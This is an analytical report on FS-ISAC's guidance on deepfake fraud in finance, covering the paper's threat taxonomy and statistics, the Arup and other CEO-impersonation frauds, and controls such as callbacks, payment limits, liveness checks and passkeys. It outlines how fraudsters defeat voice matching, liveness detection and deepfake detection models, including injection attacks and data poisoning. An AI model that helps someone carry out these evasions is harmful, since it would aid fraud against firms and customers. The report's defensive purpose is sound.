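# FS-ISAC's guidance on deepfake fraud in the financial sector

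## What the FS-ISAC paper is and how it sorts the threats

FS-ISAC's *Deepfakes in the Financial Sector* (2024) is a 16-page paper on how attackers can use AI-made video, audio and images against banks and other financial firms, and what the firms can do about it. FS-ISAC, the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center, is a private non-profit founded in 1999. Its member firms use it to warn each other about cyberattacks and fraud. FS-ISAC's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) puts the membership at more than 5,000 firms in 75 countries.

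FS-ISAC's AI Risk Working Group wrote this paper. FS-ISAC's working groups bring together specialists from member firms to write guidance on a subject. Two of the paper's ten named authors work at American Express, two at FS-ISAC itself, and one each at Wells Fargo, Fidelity, Fiserv, Ally, Goldman Sachs and LeTort Management & Trust. None works for a regulator or for a company whose main business is selling deepfake detectors.

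FS-ISAC published the paper on 24 October 2024. It had already given deepfakes a short section that February in *Combating Threats and Reducing Risks Posed by AI* (2024), but it wrote the October paper for a different audience, senior executives and board members who may know little about security. FS-ISAC is not a regulator, and the guidance is voluntary. On its own page, the working group says firms can adapt its FS-ISAC technical frameworks to their size, needs and appetite for risk.

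### The person in the fake and the person who receives it

A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. FS-ISAC's definition is wider and includes any synthetic media from generative AI (software that produces text, sound or pictures on request), so the paper covers forged driving licences as well as cloned voices.

The wide definition also leads to some odd examples. The paper has a table of eight scenarios, each paired with a real case. The scenario about impersonating bank executives is paired with a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon in May 2023, after which the Dow Jones share index fell 85 points in four minutes. Nobody impersonated an executive in that hoax. The scenario about criminals who pose as financial advisers is paired with a Sydney adviser who cloned himself to talk to his own clients.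 Another case is a journalist's test of her own bank. The scenarios are plausible enough, but not all of the real cases are crimes.

Social engineering means manipulating people into handing over money, information or access. When an attacker does this with a deepfake, FS-ISAC counts two victims, the person imitated and the person who receives the imitation. The two need different protection. A firm can work out where attackers will look for recordings once it knows whom they are likely to imitate, and it can train the people likely to receive the fake.

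The working group sorts both sets of people into the same three groups:

- Privileged employees have administrative accounts, special business permissions or executive authority. Executives are the obvious people to imitate, because they can order things done and because the public record is full of footage of them.
- Other employees have less authority and less public footage, so attackers usually capture their faces and voices from phone calls or online meetings. Their value lies in the colleagues they can hurry into a mistake. As recipients, customer-support staff are exposed because they trust the instructions they get at work.
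- Outsiders include customers, suppliers' staff and public figures. They may have had less training than bank employees in spotting a fake, and the firm has less control over what they do when one arrives.

### The nine categories

The taxonomy has nine categories. Six cover threats to the organization, and three cover threats to the technology that detects or prevents deepfakes. FS-ISAC numbers them as follows.

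1. Financial institution customer fraud: an attacker poses as a customer. A synthetic voice may fool voice-recognition software or a human wealth manager, and a copied face or fingerprint may pass an online identity check.
2. Person of interest media impersonation: an attacker imitates an employee to get past security, or imitates a celebrity, corporate leader or official to spread falsehoods and damage reputations.
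3. Deepfake-initiated social engineering schemes: these include vishing (phishing by telephone), synthetic participants in video meetings, fake social media accounts and blackmail with manipulated media. Consumers can be victims too, as when a "relative" rings in distress and needs money at once.
4. Insider threat: an employee misuses the firm's AI tools, or takes recordings of colleagues and makes the deepfake elsewhere. FS-ISAC also puts fake job candidates here, since they become insiders once someone hires them.
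5. Information operations: people spread false material about a firm or a market. FS-ISAC separates disinformation, which its authors mean to deceive, from misinformation, which people pass on without that intent.
6. Privacy threats: people may not know that deepfakes of them exist, may know and have no remedy, or may be unable to disown a fake. A firm's own failure to follow privacy rules belongs here as well.
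7. Adversarial attacks on detection models: a detection model is software that has learned from examples to tell fake media from real. Attackers can corrupt those examples, craft fakes that slip past the model, extract the model or its data, or compromise the software libraries that it depends on.
8. Insecure design of detection models: here the weakness is the builder's doing. The training data may be thin or poor, the model may fail on unfamiliar material, or nobody may be able to explain its decisions.
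9. Watermark removal or tampering: a watermark is a hidden signal in media that software can read and people do not notice. Attackers can strip or distort it, sometimes with nothing fancier than cropping or compression.

The nine categories overlap because they sort threats by different criteria. The second is based on whom the attacker imitates, the third on the method, the fourth on the attacker's position inside the firm and the fifth on the purpose. In the 2024 Hong Kong case, fraudsters used a fake chief financial officer on a video call to obtain about $25 million, which was both employee impersonation and meeting fraud. A bank that counted its incidents by category would count some of them twice, so the taxonomy works better as a checklist of things to consider.

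### From categories to controls

FS-ISAC wants each firm to do threat modelling for every category, working out who might attack a given process, how, and what they would be after. The paper lists four assets to protect: recordings of executives, customers' biometric data, detection models, and the computer infrastructure that holds all of these. It also lists five kinds of harm: market manipulation, breaches of information security, fraud, regulatory trouble, and loss of reputation. A firm matches these to its own business, decides which categories worry it most, and concentrates its effort there. FS-ISAC offers no scale for likelihood or cost, so each firm has to use its own judgement to rank the categories.

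The controls come next, meaning any measures that prevent an attack or detect one in progress. FS-ISAC recommends both kinds because prevention will sometimes fail. But the working group adds that a firm can protect some routes well enough to need no deepfake detection there, a point that deserves more than the one sentence it gets. For example, if a bank never releases money based on a voice alone, detecting a synthetic voice matters much less.

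The recommended controls differ by category. For customer fraud, FS-ISAC lists multi-factor authentication (two or more independent proofs of identity), liveness detection (checking that a face or voice comes from someone present at the time), deepfake detection software, staff training, and callbacks (an employee confirms a transaction through a contact already on file). Against insiders, it suggests limiting access to recordings, stopping people from recording video meetings, and blocking deepfake-making tools. Measures against public impersonation and information operations include monitoring social media and attaching watermarks or C2PA metadata, a signed record of a file's origin and edits. The controls for detection models are mostly good engineering practice, such as vetting software libraries and testing a vendor's model before relying on it.

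The controls look weak in two categories. The only control against privacy threats is consent for collecting biometric data, which does not protect an executive whose conference speeches are already online. The social engineering category lists detection software, training and authentication for internal video meetings, but callbacks appear under customer fraud instead. A finance director who read only the social engineering category, because it includes "meeting fraud", would miss them.

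Deepfake fraud is mostly not new, according to Mike Silverman, FS-ISAC's chief strategy and innovation officer and a contributor to the paper. He told IT Brew (2024) that deepfakes make familiar frauds more realistic and that "a lot of the established processes do hold", though he allowed that AI lowers the barrier for attackers and that some procedures need updating. The paper's conclusion is gloomier: many countermeasures are at an early stage and leave considerable risk. The two views are compatible if the weakness lies in the new technology rather than the old procedures. The paper never quite spells this out, though it would be fairly important for a board to know.

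In the press release for the paper, FS-ISAC (2024) promised two more detailed documents "in coming weeks" for the technologists who put controls into practice. FS-ISAC now lists *Deepfake Threat Taxonomy: Organizational Risks and Controls* and *Deepfake Threat Taxonomy: Threats and Controls for Detection Models and Watermarks* among its publications, without dates. They appear between a 2025 paper on post-quantum cryptography and advisories on frontier AI models, two of which FS-ISAC dates to April 2026. If the list is in order of publication, the documents took at least months to come out.

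### Where the headline figures come from

The paper opens with two statistics in large type: 1 in 10 companies have encountered deepfake fraud, and 6 in 10 executives say their firms have no protocols for deepfake risks. Both come from a survey by the business-advice site business.com, which Brooks (2024) reported in *1 in 10 Executives Say Their Companies Have Already Faced Deepfake Threats*. In May 2024 the site surveyed 244 chief executives, presidents, vice presidents and other senior managers online. Their companies had a median annual profit of $450,000, so these were mostly small businesses. Brooks gives no separate figure for banks.

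The "1 in 10" is about 25 people and covers "successful or attempted" fraud, so it includes attacks that failed. Another tenth did not know whether anyone had targeted their company. When asked which frauds had targeted their company in the past year, only 3% of respondents ticked deepfake attacks, against 49% for phishing. The "6 in 10" is rounded from 61%, but elsewhere in the same article Brooks puts the share of companies without protocols for handling deepfake attacks at 80% and does not explain the difference.

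Newer surveys give higher numbers. *1 in 4 financial institutions report deepfake incidents* (Wilson, 2026) covers a US survey of the financial sector itself, so its figure is better for a bank's board than the one in the paper. *Deepfakes Are Becoming a Costly Reality for Businesses, Report Warns* (Palmer, 2026) covers a survey in which three quarters of cybersecurity leaders reported a suspected incident within a year. Deepfakes have surely become more common since 2024, but the 3%, 25% and 75% figures shouldn't be read as a single trend, because a security chief asked about suspected incidents will remember more of them than a small-firm owner asked about fraud.

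A bigger problem is that the loss figure doesn't match its source. The paper projects that losses from "deepfake and other AI-generated frauds" will reach tens of billions of dollars within a few years, and FS-ISAC's press release puts them at $40 billion in the United States by 2027. The source is a forecast by the consultancy Deloitte, which instead wrote that generative AI could enable fraud losses to reach $40 billion, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. Deloitte scored each of the 26 types of crime that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) tracks for its exposure to generative AI, then projected growth under conservative, base and aggressive assumptions about how fast criminals adopt the technology.

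The $12.3 billion covers almost all kinds of internet crime, whether or not AI was involved. The FBI's total for all internet crime reported to it in 2023, including ransomware and undelivered goods, was $12.5 billion. The chart in the forecast's Korean edition, Deloitte's *생성형AI로 증폭되는 은행업계 딥페이크와 금융사기 위험*, has a separate label for fraud without generative AI, next to the labels for the three scenarios. Deloitte makes the same mistake in the Korean text, which calls both totals losses from AI-based fraud. The $40 billion is a forecast of fraud losses in general, with AI as one reason for their growth, and does not measure deepfake losses.

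Read that way, the forecast has been fairly accurate so far. At Deloitte's growth rate of 32% a year, $12.3 billion would grow to about $21.4 billion in 2025. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts total reported losses for that year at $20.877 billion. But the FBI also began counting AI-related complaints in 2025, and the 22,364 it received accounted for $893 million in losses, only about 4% of the total.

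| Type of crime, 2025 | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | All losses | AI share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | $8,648.6 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | $3,046.6 million | 1.0% |
| Tech or customer support | 574 | $19.5 million | $2,134.7 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence or romance | 626 | $19.0 million | $929.3 million | 2.0% |
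| Employment | 691 | $12.6 million | $362.9 million | 3.5% |
| All reported crime | 22,364 | $893.3 million | $20,877 million | 4.3% |

Business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment, is the category closest to the frauds that worry finance departments. Deloitte estimated that AI-driven email fraud could total about $11.5 billion by 2027 in its aggressive scenario. Victims reported $30 million in such losses in 2025.

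The FBI's numbers miss some AI fraud and include fraud that did not use deepfakes. Victims who never noticed the AI will not mention it, and the FBI takes the gap between AI-related and total investment losses as a sign that many do not notice. That is likely, though the same gap would appear if most of those scams involved no AI. "AI-related" also covers chatbot-written messages and invented profiles, not just cloned voices and faces, so deepfakes account for only an unknown part of the $893 million. The FBI did not track AI before 2025, so there is no earlier year to compare with.

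## Checking a payment order that seems to come from an executive

FS-ISAC describes the Hong Kong fraud in a single line, about a fake chief financial officer (CFO) in a Zoom meeting. Hong Kong police believe the fraudsters used something much cruder than a live fake that could answer questions in the CFO's voice, which is what most readers will picture. This difference changes which controls look worth having.

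### What happened in Hong Kong

The fullest official account of the fraud is the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, its June 2024 written answer to a legislator. The fraud began that January, when someone posing as the CFO at the company's UK head office emailed an employee in Hong Kong and invited them to a group video conference about confidential transactions.

The employee was the only real person on the call. The others looked and sounded like colleagues, but police superintendent Baron Chan told reporters he believed the fraudsters had downloaded videos in advance and added AI-generated voices, according to the broadcaster RTHK. HKFP reported that the footage came from YouTube. Because the meeting was prerecorded, the people on screen could not react to the employee. After the fake CFO gave his orders, the fraudsters ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the remaining payment instructions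 by instant message.

The video's only purpose was therefore to make the later text messages believable. Within a week the employee sent about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to five local bank accounts in 15 transfers. Police told The Standard that the fraudsters also contacted Hong Kong staff through WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls, and told other employees to attend the meeting. The fraud came to light only when the employee spoke to head office.

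Arup, the British engineering and design firm, later turned out to be the victim. Prakash (2024), in *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm*, quotes an Arup spokesperson who confirmed that fake voices and images were used and said the firm's internal systems were not compromised. Police had made no arrests when they announced the case in February 2024 and were still investigating in June.

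Hong Kong police began counting deepfake frauds separately in 2023 and had recorded only three by the end of May 2024: the Arup case, a loan fraud, and a smaller fraud similar to the Arup case. In the smaller fraud, an employee of a multinational trading company got a WhatsApp message on 20 May 2024 from someone posing as the UK finance chief, joined a video conference of nearly 30 minutes, and sent nearly HK$4 million to a local account. Police think the fraudsters played altered public footage in this conference too.

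### The confidential deal and the lawyer

FS-ISAC's other big payment case is from 2020, and the paper gets some of it wrong. It describes a $35 million transfer by a "Hong Kong bank manager" after a deepfake phone call, followed by emails from "bank manager and lawyer". Commsrisk's *Cloned Voice of Company Director Used for $35mn Bank Theft* quotes the court filing in which Emirati authorities asked the United States for help with evidence. The filing calls the person who paid "the Victim Company's branch manager", so he worked for the company that lost the money. Its description of the crime doesn't give the branch's city or country. *Deep Voice Facilitated $35 Million Bank Heist in 2020* (2021) instead puts him at a bank branch in the United Arab Emirates, and Commsrisk's own summary calls him the company's banker.

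This difference matters to a bank. If a bank manager relied on a customer's voice to approve a payment, the bank's own checks failed. If a company's branch manager gave the order, the bank may have received a valid instruction from an authorized person.

According to the filing, the branch manager took a call on 15 January 2020 from someone who sounded like the company's director. The manager then received emails, seemingly from the director, about an acquisition that a lawyer named Martin Zelner was supposedly coordinating. "Zelner" then sent a letter of authorization and asked for the money. Investigators traced two payments made a week after the call to accounts in the United States. Together they came to about $416,000, just over 1% of the total.

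Five years later, fraudsters used almost the same story on a finance director in Singapore, this time with video. The Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* reports that on 24 March 2025 someone posing as the CFO contacted him on WhatsApp about a restructuring, and a fake lawyer then had him sign a non-disclosure agreement. The next day he joined a Zoom call whose participants included a deepfake of the chief executive. On 26 March he sent over US$499,000. When the fraudsters asked for another US$1.4 million on 27 March, he realized it was a scam and alerted his bank, HSBC.

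The second payment never went out, and by 28 March police in the two cities had frozen or seized almost all of the first. Most of it, over US$494,000, had already reached Hong Kong. The finance director became suspicious because the fraudsters asked for more money, not because he recognized the deepfake. Police could still reach the money because he called the bank only a day after paying.

An American indictment accuses three men of using this scheme to target thousands of companies over more than a year and a half and steal about $129 million, according to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). An accounting employee would allegedly get an email from the "CEO" about a confidential transaction, then a phone or video call with an AI copy of the CEO's voice and sometimes face, then a referral to a "lawyer" who gave the wiring instructions. The alleged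 victims include a Rhode Island bank that lost $2.7 million and a British financial technology company that lost $11.6 million, according to Information Age's *CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million* (2026). Police arrested all three men between June and September 2026, and the American extradition requests are pending.

If the allegations are true, this one group took more than four times the $30.3 million that the FBI recorded for all AI-related business email compromise in 2025. The indictment covers a longer period and includes victims outside the United States, so the two sums aren't directly comparable, but the FBI's figure is probably well below the actual losses.

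Prosecutors also say that one of the men kept a script headed "Lawyer Call", meant to persuade victims not to discuss the matter with colleagues. The non-disclosure agreement in Singapore served the same purpose. Even with a convincing copy of the CEO's face, a fraudster still has to stop the victim from asking someone else in the office.

### Running the Arup fraud through the controls

Four of FS-ISAC's controls bear on this kind of fraud: authentication for video meetings, callbacks, training for particular roles, and detection software.

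The first control an employee would encounter is meeting authentication, which FS-ISAC wants firms to require for internal video conferences. FS-ISAC also warns that knowing about a meeting and looking familiar to colleagues do not prove who someone is. This is right, but authentication alone would have done little for Arup, because the fraudsters invited the employee to their own meeting, and a company can't control who gets into a meeting it doesn't host. Authentication becomes useful when the company also bars employees from acting on payment orders from calls outside its own system. With that rule, the invitation to an outside meeting would have been a warning sign.

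A callback is simpler. If the Arup employee had reached the CFO on a phone number already in the company's records before making the first transfer, the company would have lost nothing. The conversation with head office that exposed the fraud was in effect a callback, but it came after 15 payments had been made.

The phone number used to check the order has to come from the company's records, because these fraudsters supply false confirmation that can look as if it comes from independent sources. Arup's staff had WhatsApp messages, emails and one-to-one calls that all seemed to support the order, and the 2020 branch manager had a letter of authorization.

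Companies also commonly require a second person to approve large payments. FS-ISAC doesn't name this among its controls, though it would fit under "fraud reduction processes", for which FS-ISAC's example is callbacks. The amount a second approval would have saved depends on the limit that triggers it and what the company measures against that limit. The 15 transfers averaged HK$13.3 million. The table is based on the assumptions that they were all that size and that the check, once triggered, would have exposed the fraud.

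| Rule | First transfer stopped | Lost before then | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every payment to a new account | 1st | nothing | HK$200 million |
| Check single payments above HK$10 million | 1st | nothing | HK$200 million |
| Check single payments above HK$20 million | none | HK$200 million | nothing |
| Check once the week's total would pass HK$20 million | 2nd | HK$13.3 million | HK$186.7 million |
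| Check once the week's total would pass HK$50 million | 4th | HK$40 million | HK$160 million |
| Check once the week's total would pass HK$100 million | 8th | HK$93.3 million | HK$106.7 million |

The real transfers were presumably not all equal, but at least one must have been as large as the HK$13.3 million average. A single-payment limit below that amount would therefore have flagged at least one transfer, though perhaps not the first. A higher limit might have flagged none, and a fraudster who knows the limit can split the money to stay under it. A limit on the running total is harder to evade. The best rule in the table applies to payments of any size to a new account, and the fraudsters' five accounts were almost certainly new to the company.

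A second approver helps only if they check independently. The fraudsters also told other Arup employees to attend the video meeting, so a colleague could have approved the payments in good faith after seeing the same recording. The second approver should make the callback, or at least make a separate one.

The rule about calling back to verify an order also has to bind the chief executive, who is usually the person with the power to waive it. In October 2026, IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as Chairman of Singapore-Based Firm* (2026) reported that a chief executive had authorized a $36.3 million transfer for a fake acquisition after a WhatsApp call from someone posing as the chairman. He discovered the fraud when he checked the acquisition afterwards. Police seized millions of dollars, but full recovery looked difficult. A call to the real chairman would have exposed the fraud whether or not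 the caller had cloned his voice.

This problem is harder for banks, because a bank that calls a corporate customer to confirm an order may well reach the employee whom the fraudsters have just deceived, who will sincerely confirm it. Mike Silverman, FS-ISAC's strategy chief, described a similar problem with private customers to IT Brew. A customer who believes that a relative is being held for ransom asks for a transfer that looks legitimate to the bank. Silverman said banks do ask whether the customer is acting under duress, but the problem is hard to combat. A callback proves only that the customer gave the order, not that the customer has the facts right, so the bank would do better to call a second contact at the company and ask whether anyone there has spoken to the executive in person.

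Detection software, however accurate, would have helped Arup least, because someone would have had to run it on a call that the fraudsters hosted. Experts in The Standard's report suggested uploading suspicious videos to free detection sites, but an employee suspicious enough to do that would already have reason to check by phone. The later payment instructions came as text messages, which contain no face or voice for a detector to examine.

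### Relying on staff to notice

Employee training appears in more of FS-ISAC's categories than almost any other control, and the working group sensibly wants firms to tailor it to each employee's job. Wealth managers should be alert to deepfakes of rich clients asking for a transfer, and accounting staff to deepfakes of executives asking for a confidential transfer, as happened in the Arup case.

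The Arup employee was suspicious at first, but Prakash reports that he put his doubts aside before paying. Baron Chan says he did so because the people on the call looked like the real ones. Training that only teaches people to be wary would not have helped him, because he was already wary. Another officer, Tyler Chan, told The Standard that fraudsters pose as supervisors because subordinates generally don't interrupt them, and that they claim to be swamped and leave quickly so that nobody can ask for clarification. An employee in that position needs a rule for what to do next, preferably one that makes the check routine, so that calling the CFO doesn't imply he is a fake.

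Financial firms seem to have little confidence in their staff's ability to spot deepfakes, but the evidence for this is weak. Tandem (2026), a company that sells compliance and training software, polled 85 people from financial institutions during its webinar on deepfakes. Only about 8% were highly confident that their employees could detect AI-driven threats, and most of their institutions had never rehearsed a response to one. The one-in-four incident rate in Wilson's article comes from the same poll. A quarter of 85 is about 21 people, the incidents could be merely suspected, and people who attend a webinar on deepfakes are more likely than most to have a reason to worry about them. The poll also measured managers' confidence in their employees without testing whether the employees could detect deepfakes.

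The poll does suggest that few security people would want to rely on an employee's ability to see or hear a deepfake when a large payment is at stake. Tandem advises calling back through a contact established beforehand, with no exceptions for executives or important vendors. Tandem sells software for documenting such procedures, but the advice is free to follow.

### "Take off your glasses"

These cases fit well with Silverman's view that established fraud controls mostly still work. Callbacks and payment limits are older than deepfakes, and they don't depend on how good the fake is. In the cases above, no victim is reported to have called a known number before paying and still lost the money. This is limited evidence, because companies rarely publicize the attempts they stop. A determined fraudster could also try to take over the executive's phone number first, but that is a separate crime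 with its own risks, and a better voice clone doesn't make it any easier.

Silverman suggested to IT Brew a new procedure of asking the person on a video call to do something "out of the norm" that deepfake tools handle badly, such as looking a certain way or taking off their glasses. Hong Kong police similarly advise having the person turn their head up, down, left and right while watching for distortions. Prakash also suggests asking the person to change the lighting or pick up a pencil.

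Any of these would have exposed the Arup call, as would asking "Can you hear me?", because a recording can't respond. The same is true of the May 2024 case if police are right about how the fraudsters did it. But these cases don't show whether such checks would expose a live face swap, where software puts someone else's face on a real person who can hear the request and follow it. In 2021, *Deep Voice Facilitated $35 Million Bank Heist in 2020* already described DeepFaceLive, a tool that swaps faces in live camera footage.

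Some live fakes probably still smear when a hand crosses the face or the head turns to profile, but better ones probably don't, and the employee can't tell which kind the caller is using. Silverman similarly said that attackers will always try new ways around a defence. A failed challenge is therefore an excellent reason to hang up, but the employee shouldn't release money just because the caller passes one. A junior accountant who won't interrupt the CFO is also unlikely to tell him to take off his glasses as a test.

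Questions that only the real person could answer will stay useful longer, because a more realistic deepfake doesn't help a fraudster answer them. Hong Kong police also recommend them. For customers, Silverman suggests asking about recent account activity, because an email address or Social Security number is too easy to find. However, a fraudster who has been reading the company's email may know the answers, and a callback doesn't have this weakness.

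### Calls that ask for access

The frauds described so far all ended in a payment order, but vishing can also be used to steal passwords or logins. In August 2026 attackers telephoned employees at several of the largest American hedge funds. The targets included Point72, Citadel, Millennium, Two Sigma and several private equity firms, according to *Major Hedge Funds Targeted in Wave of Attempted Cyberattacks* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal. Point72 told investors that attackers had hit it, though at first it saw no sign that they had taken client information. Two Sigma said its security team had "responded quickly" and that it saw no indication that its data or systems were affected.

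The attack on Two Sigma is the clearest example here of one that failed, but the firm's statement doesn't explain what its security team did, so other firms can't copy much from it. The attempt on one unnamed fund is more instructive. According to TMTPost's *华尔街大型对冲基金遭遇网络攻击，Point 72和城堡被盯上*, callers posed as the fund's support staff and tried to get employees' login details for an authentication app. Such an app is often part of multi-factor authentication, so an employee who gives those details away undoes a control that FS-ISAC recommends.

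This kind of call may not need a voice clone. Few employees at a large firm know what the person on the help desk sounds like, so any confident stranger can pose as that person. AI may matter more for increasing the number of firms attackers can target. Vinod Paul, whose company provides cybersecurity to hedge funds, told Bloomberg that attackers who could once target 50 firms can now target 1,000.

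Some coverage of this wave mentions banks, but the bank example in *How AI is enabling voice-based hacking attacks to become riskier* (Randall, 2026) is a fake Bank of America website used to spread malware, not a phone call to a bank employee. Randall also quotes Brian McDonald, security chief at the voice-security company Mutare, who says that awareness training alone is no longer sufficient and that firms need technical controls to stop malicious calls from reaching staff. Mutare has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the Arup employee had suspicions and discarded them, which supports McDonald's point about training.

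Payment limits don't protect against a request for a login, because no money moves during the call. The callback rule still applies, so the employee hangs up and calls the help desk on its usual number. Help-desk staff also need to call back anyone who sounds like an executive and asks for a password reset, using the number the firm already has, before they reset the password.

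## Confirming who a customer or job applicant is

A callback works because the firm already has a number for the person it wants to reach. New customers and job applicants supply their own number, so the firm has to verify their identity another way. Returning customers should be easier to check, but some banks verify callers by voice alone, which a deepfake can imitate.

### Recognizing a returning customer by voice

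To set up voice matching, a customer records some speech and software turns the recording into a set of measurements. On later calls, the software measures the caller's voice, scores how closely it matches the stored measurements, and accepts the caller if the score passes a threshold. A stricter threshold keeps out more impostors but also rejects more real customers.

A voice clone imitates the features that voice-recognition software measures. In FS-ISAC's scenario, a fraudster with voice samples and stolen personal data phones a bank that checks only the caller's voice and personal details, then transfers the money out. In the paper's real case, a Wall Street Journal reporter cloned her own voice in April 2023 and fooled her bank. Another journalist, Joseph Cox, had done much the same two months earlier, according to Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account*.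 Both journalists knew their own personal details and could record as much of their voices as they liked, so their tests show that a clone can pass, but not how often a fraudster's clone would.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's current standard, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), sets a maximum false match rate of 1 in 10,000 for biometrics (recognizing people by physical traits). For logins, that rate applies to "zero-effort" impostors, who make no attempt to imitate anyone. A voice system could therefore meet the limit and still accept nearly every good voice clone.

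NIST therefore goes further in its login rules and bars voice matching altogether. It allows other biometrics, such as faces, only together with a physical authenticator, such as a security key, and requires that everyone be offered a non-biometric alternative. NIST wrote these rules for government systems, so they don't bind banks.

Many banks still offer voice verification and call it safe, according to Scamicide's blog post *Banks Are Wrong* (2026). Shearman's *When Voice Is No Longer Proof* (2026) also describes voice authentication as widely used in finance, but neither source gives a count of banks.

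American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* reports that Stearns Bank combines biometric login with multi-factor authentication and risk signals such as a change of device. Adam Gill, the bank's director of digital banking, argues for adding factors rather than abandoning biometrics. FS-ISAC similarly recommends multi-factor authentication instead of relying on voice alone. But if a fraudster can copy the voice, the other factor has to provide nearly all the protection, and FS-ISAC doesn't say which other factors are effective.

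A code sent by text message is a weak second factor. Benda (2026), in *Testimony of Paul Benda*, told a Senate committee on behalf of the American Bankers Association (ABA) that callers posing as a bank's fraud department ask customers for their authentication codes. A fraudster with a voice clone could get a code this way and then phone the bank with both the cloned voice and the code. Benda cites a survey of 14 large banks in which the average number of bank-impersonation scams of all kinds per bank rose 150% in a year, to 26,196 in 2025.

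A passkey doesn't have this weakness, because the customer has no code to read out. It is a secret cryptographic key on the customer's device that approves a login only for the bank's genuine website. NIST doesn't count any code that a customer types in as phishing-resistant, because an impostor can pass it on to the real site. The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN, 2024) listed phishing-resistant authentication as a best practice in a November 2024 alert on deepfakes, issued within three weeks of FS-ISAC's paper.

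Some customers with speech disorders talk through an assistive device. FS-ISAC also warns that the detection software used in voice checks may mistake the device for an attack, and it recommends additional authentication for these customers. Passkeys avoid this problem because they don't rely on the customer's voice.

### Opening an account with a document and a face

To open an account remotely, an applicant typically photographs a driving licence or passport and takes a selfie or short video. Software checks whether the document looks genuine, whether the face matches the photo on it, and whether a live person is in front of the camera (liveness detection). A fraudster can fake either the document or the face.

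Faking an identity document may be easier than faking a face. FS-ISAC cites an underground website that in February 2024 offered fake identification for $15, good enough to get past verification systems. If a fraudster puts his own photograph on a fake licence, he will pass both the face match and the liveness test, because he is a real person and the photograph is of him. Only the document check can stop him, and it may be the weakest of the three. In the RIVR tests of remote identity checks, liveness detection varied widely in effectiveness but did better than document validation, according to a news summary in Biometric Update's *Navigating the crossroads of identity*.

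The other approach is to steal a real person's identity and fake that person's face. The Hong Kong Government describes a syndicate that allegedly did this between September 2022 and July 2023, using face-swapping software to apply to finance companies for online loans. Police arrested nine people in August 2023. The loans came to HK$200,000 (about US$25,600), a thousandth of what Arup lost. Police found the syndicate through their own intelligence work, so the small number of known cases may be partly because lenders don't notice the fraud.

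The bank that opens a fake account may not be the one that loses money. FinCEN found that criminals had opened accounts with identities they probably made with AI, then used the accounts to receive and launder the proceeds of other frauds. The criminals in the previous section who impersonated executives needed accounts for the same purpose. FinCEN's evidence comes largely from banks' suspicious activity reports, so it leaves out fakes that no bank spotted. FinCEN asks banks to include the tag "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD" in these reports, which should at least make the known cases easier to count.

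Multi-factor authentication, which FS-ISAC lists for customer fraud, helps little in confirming who a new customer is. A fraudster who opens an account under a false name can register his own phone with it. The bank can then confirm only that the person logging in is the one who opened the account.

#### Showing a fake to the camera or bypassing the camera

Liveness detection can also fail if a bank buys a tool designed for a different type of attack. In a presentation attack, the fraudster shows the camera a photograph, a mask or a video on another screen. In an injection attack, the fraudster feeds prepared video directly into the software, which treats it as coming from the camera. Liveness tests that look for a mask or a screen may find neither in an injected video. Security Magazine makes the same distinction and notes that the older defences still work when someone is using the camera.

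FS-ISAC recommends liveness detection without mentioning this difference, a serious omission for a bank choosing a product. Data from Entrust, which sells identity checks, show that suspected injection attacks jumped in late 2023 and 2024 and have continued at a steady rate since. iProov (2025) says that very few products can detect injection, but it sells one, so a bank should ask for independent test results.

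NIST requires independent testing and sets these limits on errors:

| Error | Logging in | Opening an account remotely |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a different person who uses no fake | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Rejecting the right person | under 5 in 100 (recommended) | 1 in 100 |
| Accepting an impostor who shows the camera a fake | under 7 in 100 (recommended) | under 7 in 100 |

The 7 in 100 rate is much less reassuring than the 1 in 10,000 rate. If a product only just met the standard and each attempt independently had a 7% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 52% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because a fake that fails once will probably fail again, but a gang can try different fakes. A bank therefore needs to limit repeated attempts and look for links between applications.

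The 7 in 100 limit also covers only presentation attacks. NIST added separate controls for injection attacks and forged media in the current version of its standard. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services against that standard, now includes injection detection in its criteria, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*. Banks can therefore ask vendors for injection detection specifically, rather than just "liveness".

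NIST also lets identity services search a new applicant's face against those already on file, in case the same person has applied under another name. This is a good defence against $15 fake documents, because a fraudster with ten fake licences still has only one face of his own. NIST allows the search to wrongly match up to 1 in 1,000 applicants, so a bank with 10,000 honest applicants could get about ten false matches. It requires a person to review each match before the service turns anyone away, because the two applicants could be twins, for example.

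FinCEN's alert is more useful for the staff who handle suspicious applications. It lists nine red flags, including:

- identity documents that contradict each other, or a photo that doesn't fit the stated date of birth
- a webcam plugin that could play recorded video during a live check
- repeated "technical glitches", followed by a request to switch to another way of communicating
- a device or location that doesn't fit the documents
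- a photo that also appears in an online gallery of AI-made faces.

FinCEN cautions that no single flag proves fraud. An honest person may have a bad webcam, for example. FinCEN also says that banks often find fake documents when they re-check the papers used to open an account, so a bank shouldn't treat the first check as final.

### Hiring someone who isn't who they claim to be

A successful job applicant may get more access to a bank than any customer has. FS-ISAC gives the example of KnowBe4, a security-training company that hired a North Korean IT worker as an AI software engineer in July 2024, after the worker applied with a "deepfake identity". FS-ISAC warns that such workers may steal information, spy or earn money in breach of sanctions. Employing a sanctioned person may be illegal even if the employer was fooled.

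However, none of FS-ISAC's nine categories includes a check on job applicants, although FS-ISAC names personnel departments as likely to encounter fake candidates. Its controls against insiders cover only recordings and AI tools. They may stop an employee from making a deepfake of a colleague, but they would not catch someone who used a deepfake to get hired.

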